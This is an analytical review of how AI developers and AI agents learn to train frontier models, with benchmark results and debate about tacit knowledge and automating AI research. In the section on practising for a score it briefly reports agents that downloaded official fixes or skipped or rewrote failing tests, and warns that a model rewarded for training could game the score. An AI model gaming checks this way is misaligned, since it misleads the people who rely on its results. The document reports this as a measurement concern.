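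Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling from any third-party model. Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that this claim is narrower than it may sound. Microsoft used no synthetic text from language models in pretraining, but it did distil from its own specialist models and use synthetic environments for reinforcement learning. Neither would have transferred a rival's abilities. Outsiders can't check the training data, but if the claim is true, a team can get within about a year of the frontier without a stronger model to imitate. Microsoft AI reports that the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so strong reasoning doesn't seem to require training on a rival's answers.

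### Learning by repetition

Hugging Face advises small, well-equipped teams to build a new model every two or three months, and it cites DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team as groups that improved by releasing models often. DeepSeek's scores fit this account, rising from 95.6 for its first coding model in November 2023 to 124.6 in May 2024, 133.1 that December and 146.5 a year later.

The correlation is weak evidence that repetition caused the improvement, since a better team can also release models faster. DeepSeek also did fewer large pretraining runs than it released models. R1 and the later versions of V3 built on the same pretrained model, and Epoch's estimate of the total computation rose only from 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2. DeepSeek therefore got much more practice at the later stages of training than at pretraining from scratch. According to Interconnects, teams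 generally get only a few chances a year to change a pretraining recipe but can improve the later stages almost continuously.

Practice on small models probably fills part of this gap. About 80% of the experiments for Tülu 3 used an 8-billion-parameter model, and each finished in less than a day. Only a handful used the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The team found that results usually carried over from one size to another. That is less safe to assume for pretraining, as the history of data mixtures shows.

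### When money and staff were not enough

Meta had money, chips and people who had already trained frontier-class models. Its Llama 3.1 405B was within about a point of the record in July 2024, but nine months later Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points behind.

Part of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which had taught the leading models to reason at length by April 2025. Maverick had not been trained this way, and it was only 4.6 points behind GPT-4.5, the best model without such training. It also scored almost exactly the same as DeepSeek's original V3 with about two-thirds of the computation, by Epoch's estimate, although this leaves out the larger Llama 4 model that Meta used to help train it. Meta's engineers evidently still knew how to pretrain, but the company had fallen behind on a method that was spreading through the industry. It did not release a model rated higher than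 Maverick for another year. By then, the newest record-holder that Meta had matched was almost 22 months old.

Interconnects blames slow progress at well-resourced companies mostly on management. Managers may insist on a technical plan that experiments don't support, or force each group's contribution into the final model. Large organisations can also do plenty of good research without "being able to put it together". The essay suggests that Meta was still looking for a culture that would make full use of its talent, but offers no inside evidence about Llama 4. If this is right, some of the necessary know-how lies in how the organisation works, such as who may stop a run or reject a colleague's idea, and a company can't acquire it just by hiring good engineers.

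Meta then reorganised in mid-2025, creating Meta Superintelligence Labs and hiring heavily from its rivals. Muse Spark followed about nine months later, with a lag of five months. That speed fits the view that experienced people bring the missing know-how with them. But Meta changed its leadership, staff and methods at the same time, and had far more computing power than a start-up, so it is unclear which of these mattered. The improvement was also incomplete, as Muse Spark 1.2, released in August 2026, lagged by eight months.

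Other rich companies have lagged further. Amazon's Nova Pro, released in December 2024, scored lower than the original GPT-4, which was then almost 21 months old. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that other developers train on, released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 with a lag of nearly 18 months. These results don't prove that either company failed, because Nova Pro was not meant to be Amazon's largest model and Nvidia publishes models partly to encourage people to use its hardware. Mistral AI has much less computing power than either, but its founders had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind. Its Medium 3.5 lagged by 16 months in April 2026.

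### Whether text could have carried it

Skilled, well-funded teams have taken about one and a half to three years to learn to train models near the frontier, and they have copied individual advances in months. Knowledge that spreads this fast can't depend on long apprenticeship inside one or two companies. If it did, DeepSeek should have failed, or at least taken much longer than xAI.

None of these companies learned from text alone, however. xAI and Microsoft AI hired people who had done similar work, and Moonshot's founder had worked at two of the leading laboratories. All four could run thousands of experiments and see what failed. When a company reaches the frontier after reading papers, hiring veterans, copying software and practising for two years, outsiders can't easily tell which of these mattered most.

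DeepSeek comes closest to a test of whether developers can learn to train frontier models from published knowledge, because few of its staff had worked at a leading American laboratory. But they had High-Flyer's experience with GPU clusters, and they trained many smaller models before V3. Their success suggests that papers, open software and practice can replace direct contact with leading laboratories. Judging how much practice contributed would require knowing how often their early runs failed, and whether they found the fixes in publications or worked them out themselves.

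## How AI systems acquire training know-how, and how far they have got

DeepSeek's engineers had papers, open software and several years of practice to learn from. An AI system can use the same sources, and its developer can also train it directly on the job.

| Route | What the system learns from | Skills it could teach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers, code and issue threads | What other people did, and sometimes why | Standard settings, known remedies, known bugs | Authors leave things out |
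| Studying a developer's private run logs | What happened after each change, including failures | Diagnosing faults, recognizing false alarms | Logs rarely show what a different choice would have done |
| Trial and error on small runs | A measured loss or test score within hours | Tuning settings, writing fast code, comparing data | Small runs can rank options wrongly |
| Reinforcement learning on training tasks | A score for each complete attempt, used to adjust the system's own parameters | Working habits, such as what to test first and when to stop experimenting | Attempts are expensive, and a model may learn to game the score |

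### Recovering what papers leave out

*What Papers Don't Tell You* describes PaperRepro, a program that writes working code for a machine-learning paper in three steps:

1. It finds the cited papers whose published code is most relevant, then decides which parts to reuse, which to adapt and which to write afresh.
2. It runs the result, compares the scores with the ones in the paper, and revises the code.
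3. It consults notes on habits that recur in similar papers, such as the usual range for a setting. It compiled these notes earlier by reproducing groups of related papers.

The test covered 40 recent papers. PaperRepro and its five rivals all used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. The measure was

gap = |official score − copy's score| / the larger of the two,

so a copy that scores 72% where the official code scores 80% has a gap of 10%. Code that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, against 34.7% for the best rival, AutoReproduce. The improvement of 24.68% in the paper's summary is therefore a difference in percentage points.

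Running and revising the code mattered most. On papers about recommender systems, the gap rose from about 11% to 50% without this step, to 37% without the notes on similar papers, and to 22% without the analysis of cited code. But PaperRepro had a target score, which developers of a new model usually lack. The papers also dealt with recommender systems, time series and graphs, so the result provides little evidence about training large language models.

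The paper takes its labels from Collins but changes their meaning. It calls knowledge relational if PaperRepro can find it in the code of cited papers. This is close to Collins's sense, because the authors could have mentioned it. Knowledge is somatic if PaperRepro can find it only by running code, as with a training schedule, whereas Collins used the word for skills of the human body and brain. Collective knowledge, in the paper, consists of conventions that many research teams share. PaperRepro wrote these down, and the notes also helped other language models, with average gains of 9.4% to 13.2%. Collins reserved the term for social understanding that is hard to write down. By his definitions, nearly everything PaperRepro recovered was relational.

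### Racing to train a small model

The NanoGPT speed-run is a public competition to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. It began in June 2024 at 45 minutes, and by May 2025 the record was below three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the improvements into tasks. An AI agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the next, with or without a written hint. Its score is

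(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record).

If the record fell from 300 seconds to 250, an agent that reaches 280 has recovered 40% of the improvement. The hints ranged from a sketch of the code to a short paper, so the tasks test whether a system can apply an idea after reading about it. Agents built on models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 struggled even with detailed hints. Those models are now far behind the best, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring progress.

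Later systems did better by trying many ideas and keeping those that worked. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a search with Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. It changed the architecture and hyperparameters and averaged the parameters of several checkpoints. The gain is large partly because the starting program was slow; months earlier, human competitors had reached the same loss in under three minutes. On a second task, in reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result by tuning hyperparameters, but it soon stopped improving.

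Beating the current record is a harder test. *Aster* (2026), a report by the makers of an AI research system, describes how the system lowered the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in eight rounds by making low-level GPU code more efficient. Two earlier AI systems had improved the record by 1.3% and 0.9%. These gains are small compared with the roughly 28-fold reduction that came before them, but the newer system found savings that skilled competitors had missed.

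An agent can also record lessons from its experiments. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents trained models of up to 100 million parameters and kept a "playbook" of what they learned. One agent, based on Claude Opus, noted that the number of tokens a program processes per second was the best predictor of the final loss, accounting for about 85% of the variation. The rule had exceptions, such as two of the agent's designs that reached almost the same loss at 163,000 and 121,000 tokens per second. It is also more useful when training time is limited than when good text is scarce. Writing down such a rule codifies some of the agent's experience, but somebody still has to know when the rule doesn't apply.

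### Whole training stages in twelve hours

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents larger jobs. It tested 11 agents, each combining one of seven language models with Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model run commands. Three of the six tasks were about training. For each, an agent had 12 hours and four Nvidia GB300 GPUs but no internet access, so it had to recall any published technique that the supplied files did not include.

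In the pretraining task, the agent designed a language model and trained it from scratch. The score was the model's perplexity (e raised to the loss) on private web text. In the mid-training task, the agent chose data from 15 public datasets to prepare a one-billion-parameter model for a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. The model was then tested on mathematics, programming and science, using tests the agent could not see. In the third task, the agent built the software for reinforcement learning and used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. The table compares seven of the agents with recipes published by human experts.

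| Agent | Pretraining: perplexity (lower is better) | Mid-training: later test accuracy | Reinforcement learning: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 12.77 | 31.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 12.89 | 20.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 13.33 | 17.8% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 13.60 | 5.1% | 42.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 14.81 | 9.9% | 41.0% |
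| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 17.58 | 15.5% | 44.2% |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | failed | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| Published human recipe | 14.17 | 17.5% | 53.9% |
| No training at this stage | – | 9.5% | 38.4% |

Opus 5.5 beat the human pretraining recipe with about half as much computation, so its advantage didn't come from faster software. It measured how fast the hardware ran, chose a smaller model that suited the time available, and used the Muon optimizer. It also lowered the learning rate over the last 40% of the run, compared with the last 1.3% in the human recipe. Jitter probably hid some of what the human recipe's model had learned, as it does in any run stopped at a high learning rate. The human recipe came from OLMo 2, a much longer project, and an experienced engineer with the same 12 hours would probably have changed the schedule too. The comparison shows that Opus 5.5 can adapt a recipe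 to a new budget, but not that it would beat an expert doing the same.

Opus 5.5's mid-training mixture produced nearly double the accuracy of the human mixture, but much of the gain came from getting the model to present answers it could already partly work out. That is a narrower skill than choosing data for a generally capable model. Opus 5.5 took 97% of its text from worked solutions and trained the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit and answer in the right format. It also did good diagnostic work: when it tested the model and found it writing whole programs where the grader required a function, it added examples of functions. On the science questions, every trained model, including Opus 5.5's, did no better than guessing.

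In reinforcement learning, the three strongest agents roughly matched the human recipe. Opus 5.5 and the recipe's model each solved 18 problems that the other missed. The three agents also dealt with two of the numerical problems that trouble human teams. They made updates large enough not to be lost to bfloat16 rounding, and they corrected for the mismatch between the training and inference software.

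The other eight agents had the general method but got details wrong. Some made updates so small that rounding erased them. Others reloaded the optimizer's state and accidentally fixed the learning rate at an early value, or trained the experts but didn't save them in the finished model. MiniMax M3 with Codex left the results of the model's commands out of the training text, and its model ended up worse than before. All these systems have presumably read about reinforcement learning, so reading alone evidently doesn't guarantee a working run. Kimi K3 with Claude Code beat the human pretraining recipe, but then chose mid-training data that left its model worse than if it had skipped mid-training.

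### Searching a developer's own records

Private logs contain the failed attempts that papers omit. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how a new team used such logs while training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team's agents could search the run's measurements, more than 130 versions of the training code, 106 settings and 1,053 subsets of data. The team also recorded explanations it had ruled out, so that nobody would investigate them twice.

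During two trial runs, agents noticed that tokens were concentrated in a few experts in certain layers, although the average over all layers looked normal. They searched the code history and traced the problem to a change in the penalty for uneven loads and its interaction with the optimizer. The team cut the penalty to a hundredth of its former strength, lowered the learning rate and switched the optimizer for the component that assigns tokens to experts. After three trillion tokens, the imbalance in one affected layer was about 5 on the team's scale, compared with more than 14 in the second trial run. But the imbalance later rose sharply, and because the team had changed several things at once, nobody knows whether the agents had found the main cause.

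The diagnoses of data faults are more convincing because the agents could find the offending text. When someone typed only "deepseek", one trial model produced what looked like a password, followed by the same configuration file over and over. Agents wrote programs to search all the data for similar patterns and found badly cleaned configuration files among the code. People decided which suspected faults to investigate first and approved each repair. Another diagnosis was a silent bug that changed the order of the data after a restart divided the batch differently among the GPUs.

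In all, the team resolved five such faults in about a month. It says similar diagnoses can take months without the shared record, but it had no comparison group. It also doesn't report how many of the agents' explanations were wrong, which a developer would need to know before letting the agents make repairs unsupervised.

These agents looked things up in records, so most of the know-how stayed there, and a rival that obtained the same language model would not get it. A developer could also train a model on its logs, but would have to allow for what the logs leave out. For example, if engineers always roll back after a wide spike, the logs can't show how often the run would have recovered by itself.

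### Finding rules that experts can't state

Logs and code also record what experts do, which may reveal more than their explanations. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with 700 mathematics tutoring conversations in which a child makes a mistake, a novice tutor replies, and an expert writes a better reply. Based on examples, GPT-4o wrote a list of steps that seemed to guide the experts. Cho and colleagues compared this with a list that earlier researchers had compiled by interviewing expert tutors.

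The researchers gave the lists to GPT-4o and to people with no experience of teaching mathematics, in groups of 85 to 99. In both cases, the model's list led to better replies than the experts' own list, but only if the model had seen the conversations. GPT-4o also graded the replies and could have favoured its own advice, but human tutors checked a sample of its ratings. Further analysis indicated that the model's list mainly captured how experts phrase their help.

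This is evidence that a language model can turn some unspoken habits into instructions that strangers can use. The method would be harder to apply to engineers who train models. Each tutoring example is a few lines long and shows how a novice and an expert responded to the same student mistake. A training log may contain one decision made after days of discussion, with no record of what a less experienced engineer would have done.

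An AI system that learns from examples can pick up regularities that nobody has managed to write down, so it may not need know-how to be put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared two ways of predicting human verdicts, such as whether programmers accept a proposed software change. One model saw only scores on written criteria, while another also learned directly from the texts and verdicts. In software engineering, the written criteria did not account for 8% to 28% of what the researchers could predict, depending on the task. The researchers acknowledge that the gap may come from something other than tacit knowledge, and none of their tasks concerned model training. A system might learn in the same way which loss curves worry an experienced engineer, if someone collected enough of those judgements.

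### Predicting experiments and practising for a score

Experienced researchers save computing time by guessing which experiments will succeed. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work. A forecaster who keeps 70% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones leaves 34 to test, of which 7 work. The team then needs about five experiments for each success instead of ten, even though the forecaster misjudges 30% of the ideas.

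Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. They also repeat Anthropic's claim that the same is true of choosing a worthwhile next step. Forecasts of published results are easier to test than forecasts at the frontier, where the architecture may be new and nobody outside the company can see the results. A fair test would use experiments that finished after the model's training data ended, because the model might remember earlier results.

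Forecasting also suits reinforcement learning because it needs no new training runs. A developer can show a model two old experiments, ask which one did better and check the answer in the log. Learning to carry out a training project takes much more compute. With GRPO, a group of sixteen attempts at one of the 12-hour tasks in *Singularity-Bench* would take 768 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would be enough for only about 130 such groups. PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents post-train an existing model, takes less compute, at about 10 GPU-hours per attempt, according to *No Second Run*.

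The score also has to reward the right behaviour. When the 801 team (named after its model) collected agents' attempts at software tasks, it had to check for agents that downloaded the official fix, or skipped or rewrote failing tests. A model that practises training models for a reward could learn similar tricks, such as training on text that resembles the test. Zhou and colleagues tested agents as their developers had released them, so their results don't show how much of the agents' skill came from such practice rather than from reading.

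### What developers say about their own work

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The company also says AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

These figures are self-reported and don't measure training skill separately. A model can write most of the code for an experiment that a person designed, and the remaining code may include the parts hardest to get right. The 26% covers research and development of every kind, from routine data processing to work on the training program, so it can't show whether AI systems can find a bug in a large training run or decide when to stop the run.

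Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. OpenAI chose the tasks, but it has little reason to understate its own model's ability. AI systems seem to be worse at this kind of diagnosis than at writing code.

### Where the tests are too easy

An agent in *Singularity-Bench* learns within 12 hours whether its design worked. The pretraining run used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations at the best settings, while MAI-Base-1 took nearly 60,000 times as many. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are much smaller than real development but consider them a useful proxy for the skills involved.

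Some problems appear only in long runs. The imbalance in the 801 model's main run grew most between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, while Opus 5.5's pretraining run ended after 22 billion. A short run is also unlikely to reveal slowly drifting logits, a data loader that slows down over time, or the effect of repeating a scarce source of text many times. An agent could become excellent at 12-hour runs without encountering these problems.

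Mistakes are also easier to recover from when experiments can be repeated quickly. If an agent's first design fails after twenty minutes, the agent can try another, but developers who can afford only one full pretraining run have to decide which risks to accept before seeing the result.

Automatic scoring does not solve the problem of choosing what to measure. For the 801 model, average test scores hardly changed between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, which suggested that training had stalled. But after the team gave each checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better, with scores rising from 65.3 to 66.8. The checkpoint that ranked first after fine-tuning had ranked sixth before it. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so differences this small could partly be chance. Still, an agent rewarded for the original score would have had no reason to continue the run.

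### How strong the evidence is for each skill

| Skill | Evidence that AI systems have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing hyperparameters and architecture for small runs | Strong | Several systems beat published recipes or records |
| Carrying those choices over to a frontier run | Weak | Formulas help, but agents' tests stop at small scale |
| Choosing the data mixture | Moderate | Search programs work; one agent far outdid a human mixture, while most did worse than it |
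| Finding bugs and data faults | Moderate with good records, weak without them | Five diagnoses in one project; GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks |
| Running reinforcement learning | Moderate | Three agents matched a human recipe for 12 hours |
| Predicting which experiments will work | Moderate | Systems outdo experts in some situations |
| Keeping a long run stable | Weak | Programs restart runs automatically; agents have helped to diagnose instability |
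| Deciding whether to stop or change an expensive run | Almost none | People kept this decision in the 801 project |

The ratings apply to the best systems. A typical agent in *Singularity-Bench* was much less reliable. Even strong agents appear to have had only one scored run per task, so a second run might have given a different result.

The two weakest entries concern decisions that a developer faces only a few times a year. Researchers could test these decisions without risking a real run by replaying the logs of finished runs, hiding what happened next, and asking both agents and experienced engineers whether to wait, roll back or change the recipe. The K2 team's public logs would supply many cases. The logs would be enough to judge the answers in the easy cases, where a run recovered by itself or failed again after a restart. In the other cases, someone would have to continue training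 from a saved checkpoint to find out who was right.

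## Whether acquiring this know-how requires general learning ability

AI systems are weakest at the rare, expensive decisions in large-scale model training, and people disagree about whether learning to make them requires general learning ability. If it doesn't, developers might automate AI research well before other work.

### The case that only a general learner could do it

The argument for general learning ability has five premises:

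1. What developers need to know changes with each new scale and architecture.
2. The largest runs are rare, so a system would have to learn the new part from a handful of examples.
3. Some of the knowledge exists at first only in conversation among people who train models.
4. Only a system that learns on the job, as people do, can pick up knowledge that is new, rare and unwritten.
5. A system that could learn this way in model training could also do so in other fields.

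The know-how keeps changing. Developers who replaced AdamW with Muon had to recheck their scaling exponents, and Marin's 32-billion-parameter model needed a safeguard that its smaller model did not need. But the methods for finding the right settings, such as extrapolating from small runs, have lasted longer than the settings. A system that mastered these methods would have much less to relearn after each change.

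Full-size training runs are rare. A developer that completes three a year has seen only fifteen after five years, probably with several different architectures. Human experts also have few runs to learn from, so their judgement about large runs must come either from smaller runs, which an AI system can study too, or from an ability to generalize from very few cases. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, people may learn more from fifteen runs than a model could, but nobody has measured how much people learn from them.

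### Knowledge that starts as conversation

Collins has long argued that skills that depend on belonging to a society are hard for machines. In a 1998 book, he and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished actions that people can repeat by making the same movement, such as a salute, from actions that must change with the social situation, such as a greeting. He now thinks neural networks have succeeded partly because they are closer to being embedded in human society than earlier programs were.

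Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that this embedding is still incomplete. In their account, new scientific knowledge develops mainly through talk in small, closed groups of experts, who write it down later. Language models learn from the written record, so they miss new knowledge until it is written down.

Collins and Thorne's main example comes from gravitational-wave physics. Collins sent several physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard type of detector. One of them called it professionally done, but they all chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, for instance, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements by spending years among other experts. A program could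 count citations, but it would still need a way to weigh them, and a program that rejected everything unusual would also reject real discoveries.

Collins and Thorne also return to the TEA laser. Its heavy capacitor had to be connected to the top electrode, and someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. People who had learned from a group with a working laser mounted it upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. Builders later explained why and wrote it down, but Collins and Thorne think new unwritten habits will keep appearing for as long as a science advances.

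Their experiment with language models is less convincing. It used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box then doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 language models they tested recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did, but Collins and Thorne had discarded four other human replies, including a bare "yes", and the puzzle doesn't specify what the contestant wants. They expect models to solve the puzzle once people have written about it, so only a fresh one could test newer models fairly.

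In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with questions closer to expert work. They asked models to write up a fictional detection of a neutron star spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. None pointed out that the LIGO detector could not have identified such a system. This is better evidence of missing insider knowledge, although the models were not asked to check the finding.

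For model training, the key question is whether an AI system would be excluded from conversations among practitioners. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as part of these conversations, and a developer can give its own system access to those. They accept that a model could learn from speech too, but worry that nobody could control so much input. This is less of a concern inside a company, where only staff take part. They also think a system would need a structured apprenticeship. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacked the general training in physics that their judgements required.

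Records of a community's decisions may also convey some of what its members never write down. Spangher and colleagues trained models on human verdicts, and their results suggest this. The part of the judgement that written criteria missed tended to be larger when more people were involved (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect if that part were collective.

The argument also depends on people making the discoveries. If AI agents run the experiments, new practices and unexpected results appear first in the agents' logs, and the human experts may have to catch up with the agents.

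Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal science", in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress depends only on time and resources. They see no reason why machines could not contribute there, and give molecular biology as an example. Tuning a known architecture to reach a fixed loss comes close to this description, but experienced teams still disagree about questions such as whether a new architecture needs an old safeguard, so those questions do not fit it.

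### Two meanings of tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, which seems to contradict Collins. But she uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom tacit knowledge is a rule that guides a system's behaviour without being explicitly represented in it. Davies set three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
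- A single internal mechanism handles all the cases that follow the same rule.
- Inputs with similar meanings share some property that activates this mechanism.

A system that had memorized every answer separately would fail the second condition, even if all its answers were correct.

Davies thought neural networks failed the third. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the identical pattern doesn't recur. Budding replies that similar representations are enough, because language models place words with related meanings close together and seem to process them in similar ways. As evidence for a shared mechanism, she cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. When asked for walking directions to the tower, the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg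 Gate. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether this counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

Collins classifies knowledge by what prevents people from passing it on in words, whereas Davies's definition concerns how a system stores it. The location of the Eiffel Tower is not tacit in Collins's sense, because people can state it. A physicist's feel for which papers to ignore would be tacit in his sense, however the brain stores it. A model with one internal mechanism for lowering the learning rate as width increases would have tacit knowledge of that rule under Davies's definition, even though engineers can write the rule down.

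Budding's argument therefore counters the idea that a machine can use only rules someone has written out for it. It doesn't show that a model can acquire a community's judgement if nothing in its training data reflects that judgement.

### Learning on the job

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) makes the best-known argument about learning on the job. It calls the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement through work, a huge bottleneck. The full essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Patel says people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model can learn his preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends.

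Patel expects written summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere, because so much of that work is text. Even there, he found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary had left out the reason for the change. A poor record could explain that failure as well as an inability to learn could, and a fuller log, like the one in the 801 project, might have prevented it.

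In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. That December, he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but that a human-level version might take another five to ten years.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees that this must delay AI research. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can imitate. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree. Another reply, by a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, describes developers retraining a model on its own work every week, then every day. Even monthly retraining would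 be frequent enough for decisions that arise a few times a year, if the model could learn from only a few examples.

Even if training models did require learning quickly from experience, a system that could do it might not be a general learner. It could have become good at learning about new optimizers by practising on hundreds of others, and that skill would help little with editing videos. The argument for general learning ability needs a reason to expect the skill to transfer, and nobody has yet tested whether it does.

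### The case that a narrower system is enough

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Training work is digital, and its results are measurable.
2. Small runs give a system plenty of cheap practice, and what it learns from them carries over to large ones.
3. Codification keeps reducing the part that needs judgement.
4. A system can replace the remaining judgement with more experiments.

Several writers who expect rapid AI progress say that automating AI research would be enough to cause it, but they make different assumptions about the skills involved. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that hundreds of millions of AI systems could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, his argument requires automating only AI research, not every job. But the workers he imagines are already general systems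 that could take over a remote employee's job, so he doesn't need to show that a narrow system could acquire these research skills.

Chan and colleagues base their argument more on the nature of the work. AI agents can test a change quickly, while biologists often have to wait longer for noisier results from the physical world. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work. Chan and colleagues treat tasks that resist automation as a possible bottleneck, so they do not assume that every part of the skill is easy to learn.

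Greenblatt comes closest to saying that a weaker learner would be enough. He expects AI systems to make up for slow learning with many practice tasks, a lot of computation and far more data than a person could study. He therefore thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research before it can learn from limited experience as efficiently as the best people.

Measurable results are an advantage in acquiring this know-how. Chuma and colleagues recount a dispute in which Polanyi held that people need tacit foreknowledge to search for something they don't yet know, and Herbert Simon replied that they need only a way to generate candidates and a test to recognize a solution. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, partly support Simon. They search by generating and testing candidates, but they choose which ones to pursue using learned valuations that nobody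 can state. An exact test allowed them to acquire something like tacit judgement.

Most sciences have no such test for a new idea. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) collected ratings from 6,749 scientists and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. In model training, the loss is a much more reliable measure, but it doesn't show which abilities a developer should aim for or whether a lower loss will produce a better finished model.

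The least secure premise is that results from small runs transfer to large ones. Formulas for learning rates have worked over a wide range, but small runs have produced wrong rankings of data mixtures and missed faults that develop slowly. Chan and colleagues say more data are needed to settle how much small experiments can reveal about frontier runs.

If Collins and Thorne are right, codification may never catch up with new designs. But a narrow system doesn't need every skill written down if it can learn the rest from practice before each new design becomes obsolete.

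How far experiments can replace judgement depends on how much computation they take. Suppose a test run takes 1% of the computation of the final run. Trying 20 values of one setting then takes a fifth of a final run, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no choices takes 1,024 test runs, or about ten final runs, which is within the range of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. With five more choices, the total rises to about 330 final runs. A good search method would skip most combinations, but this requires some way to tell which ones to skip.

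If an effect appears only at full size, each test of it costs as much as a final run and takes weeks or months. More experiments can therefore replace judgement only where small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, so the last premise depends on the second.

### Positions in between

An AI system might learn quickly within AI research but not in other fields. Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. Developers could give such a system endless practice by varying the architecture, data and optimizer, so that each new design resembled ones it had practiced on. Training models also draws on knowledge of hardware, programming and the subjects in the corpus, but a language model already has much of this from pretraining. It could have this broad knowledge without being able to learn a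 new subject quickly.

Another possibility is that AI systems do most of the work and people make a few important decisions, as in the 801 project. If a 200-day project includes 20 days of decisions that only people can make, automating everything else could make it up to ten times as fast, though the time needed for training runs would reduce the gain. The system would also have to recognize which decisions to refer to people. This can be hard, because a risky decision may look safe. Marin's team had good reasons to think it could safely leave out query-key normalization.

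People might also lose the judgement that this arrangement depends on. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) argues that scientists learn which questions are worth pursuing through debate and disagreement, and may lose these experiences if language models take over more of their intellectual work. A company that has experienced people supervising its training runs today could have no one to replace them in ten years.

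The training that produces this skill might also produce general ability, since practice at planning experiments and finding faults could help a model in other fields. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) casts doubt on this by noting that AI companies still pay for separate practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If practice carried over widely, they would presumably need fewer such environments.

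An automated AI researcher that lacks general learning ability might still invent a way to give AI systems that ability. The *AI 2027* author expects this, and sees a 50% chance that AI will learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028, because automated research would bring forward discoveries that now seem years away. The distinction between narrow and general systems would then be short-lived. But if inventing better learning methods requires judgement that the narrow system lacks, people would have to make the breakthrough first.

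### What would count against each position

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training frontier models requires general learning ability | A system completes several large projects with new architectures unaided, but needs long practice to learn unrelated office work |
| A system that learns slowly is enough | Systems with ample practice and computation keep failing on new architectures until people show them what to do |
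| A system can learn quickly in AI research alone | Across many systems, those that adapt fastest to new optimizers also learn unrelated jobs fastest |
| People need to make only a few decisions | The costliest failures usually come from choices that the system never referred to anyone |
| Practice at training models produces general ability | Systems become much better at training models but no faster at learning fields they have not practised |

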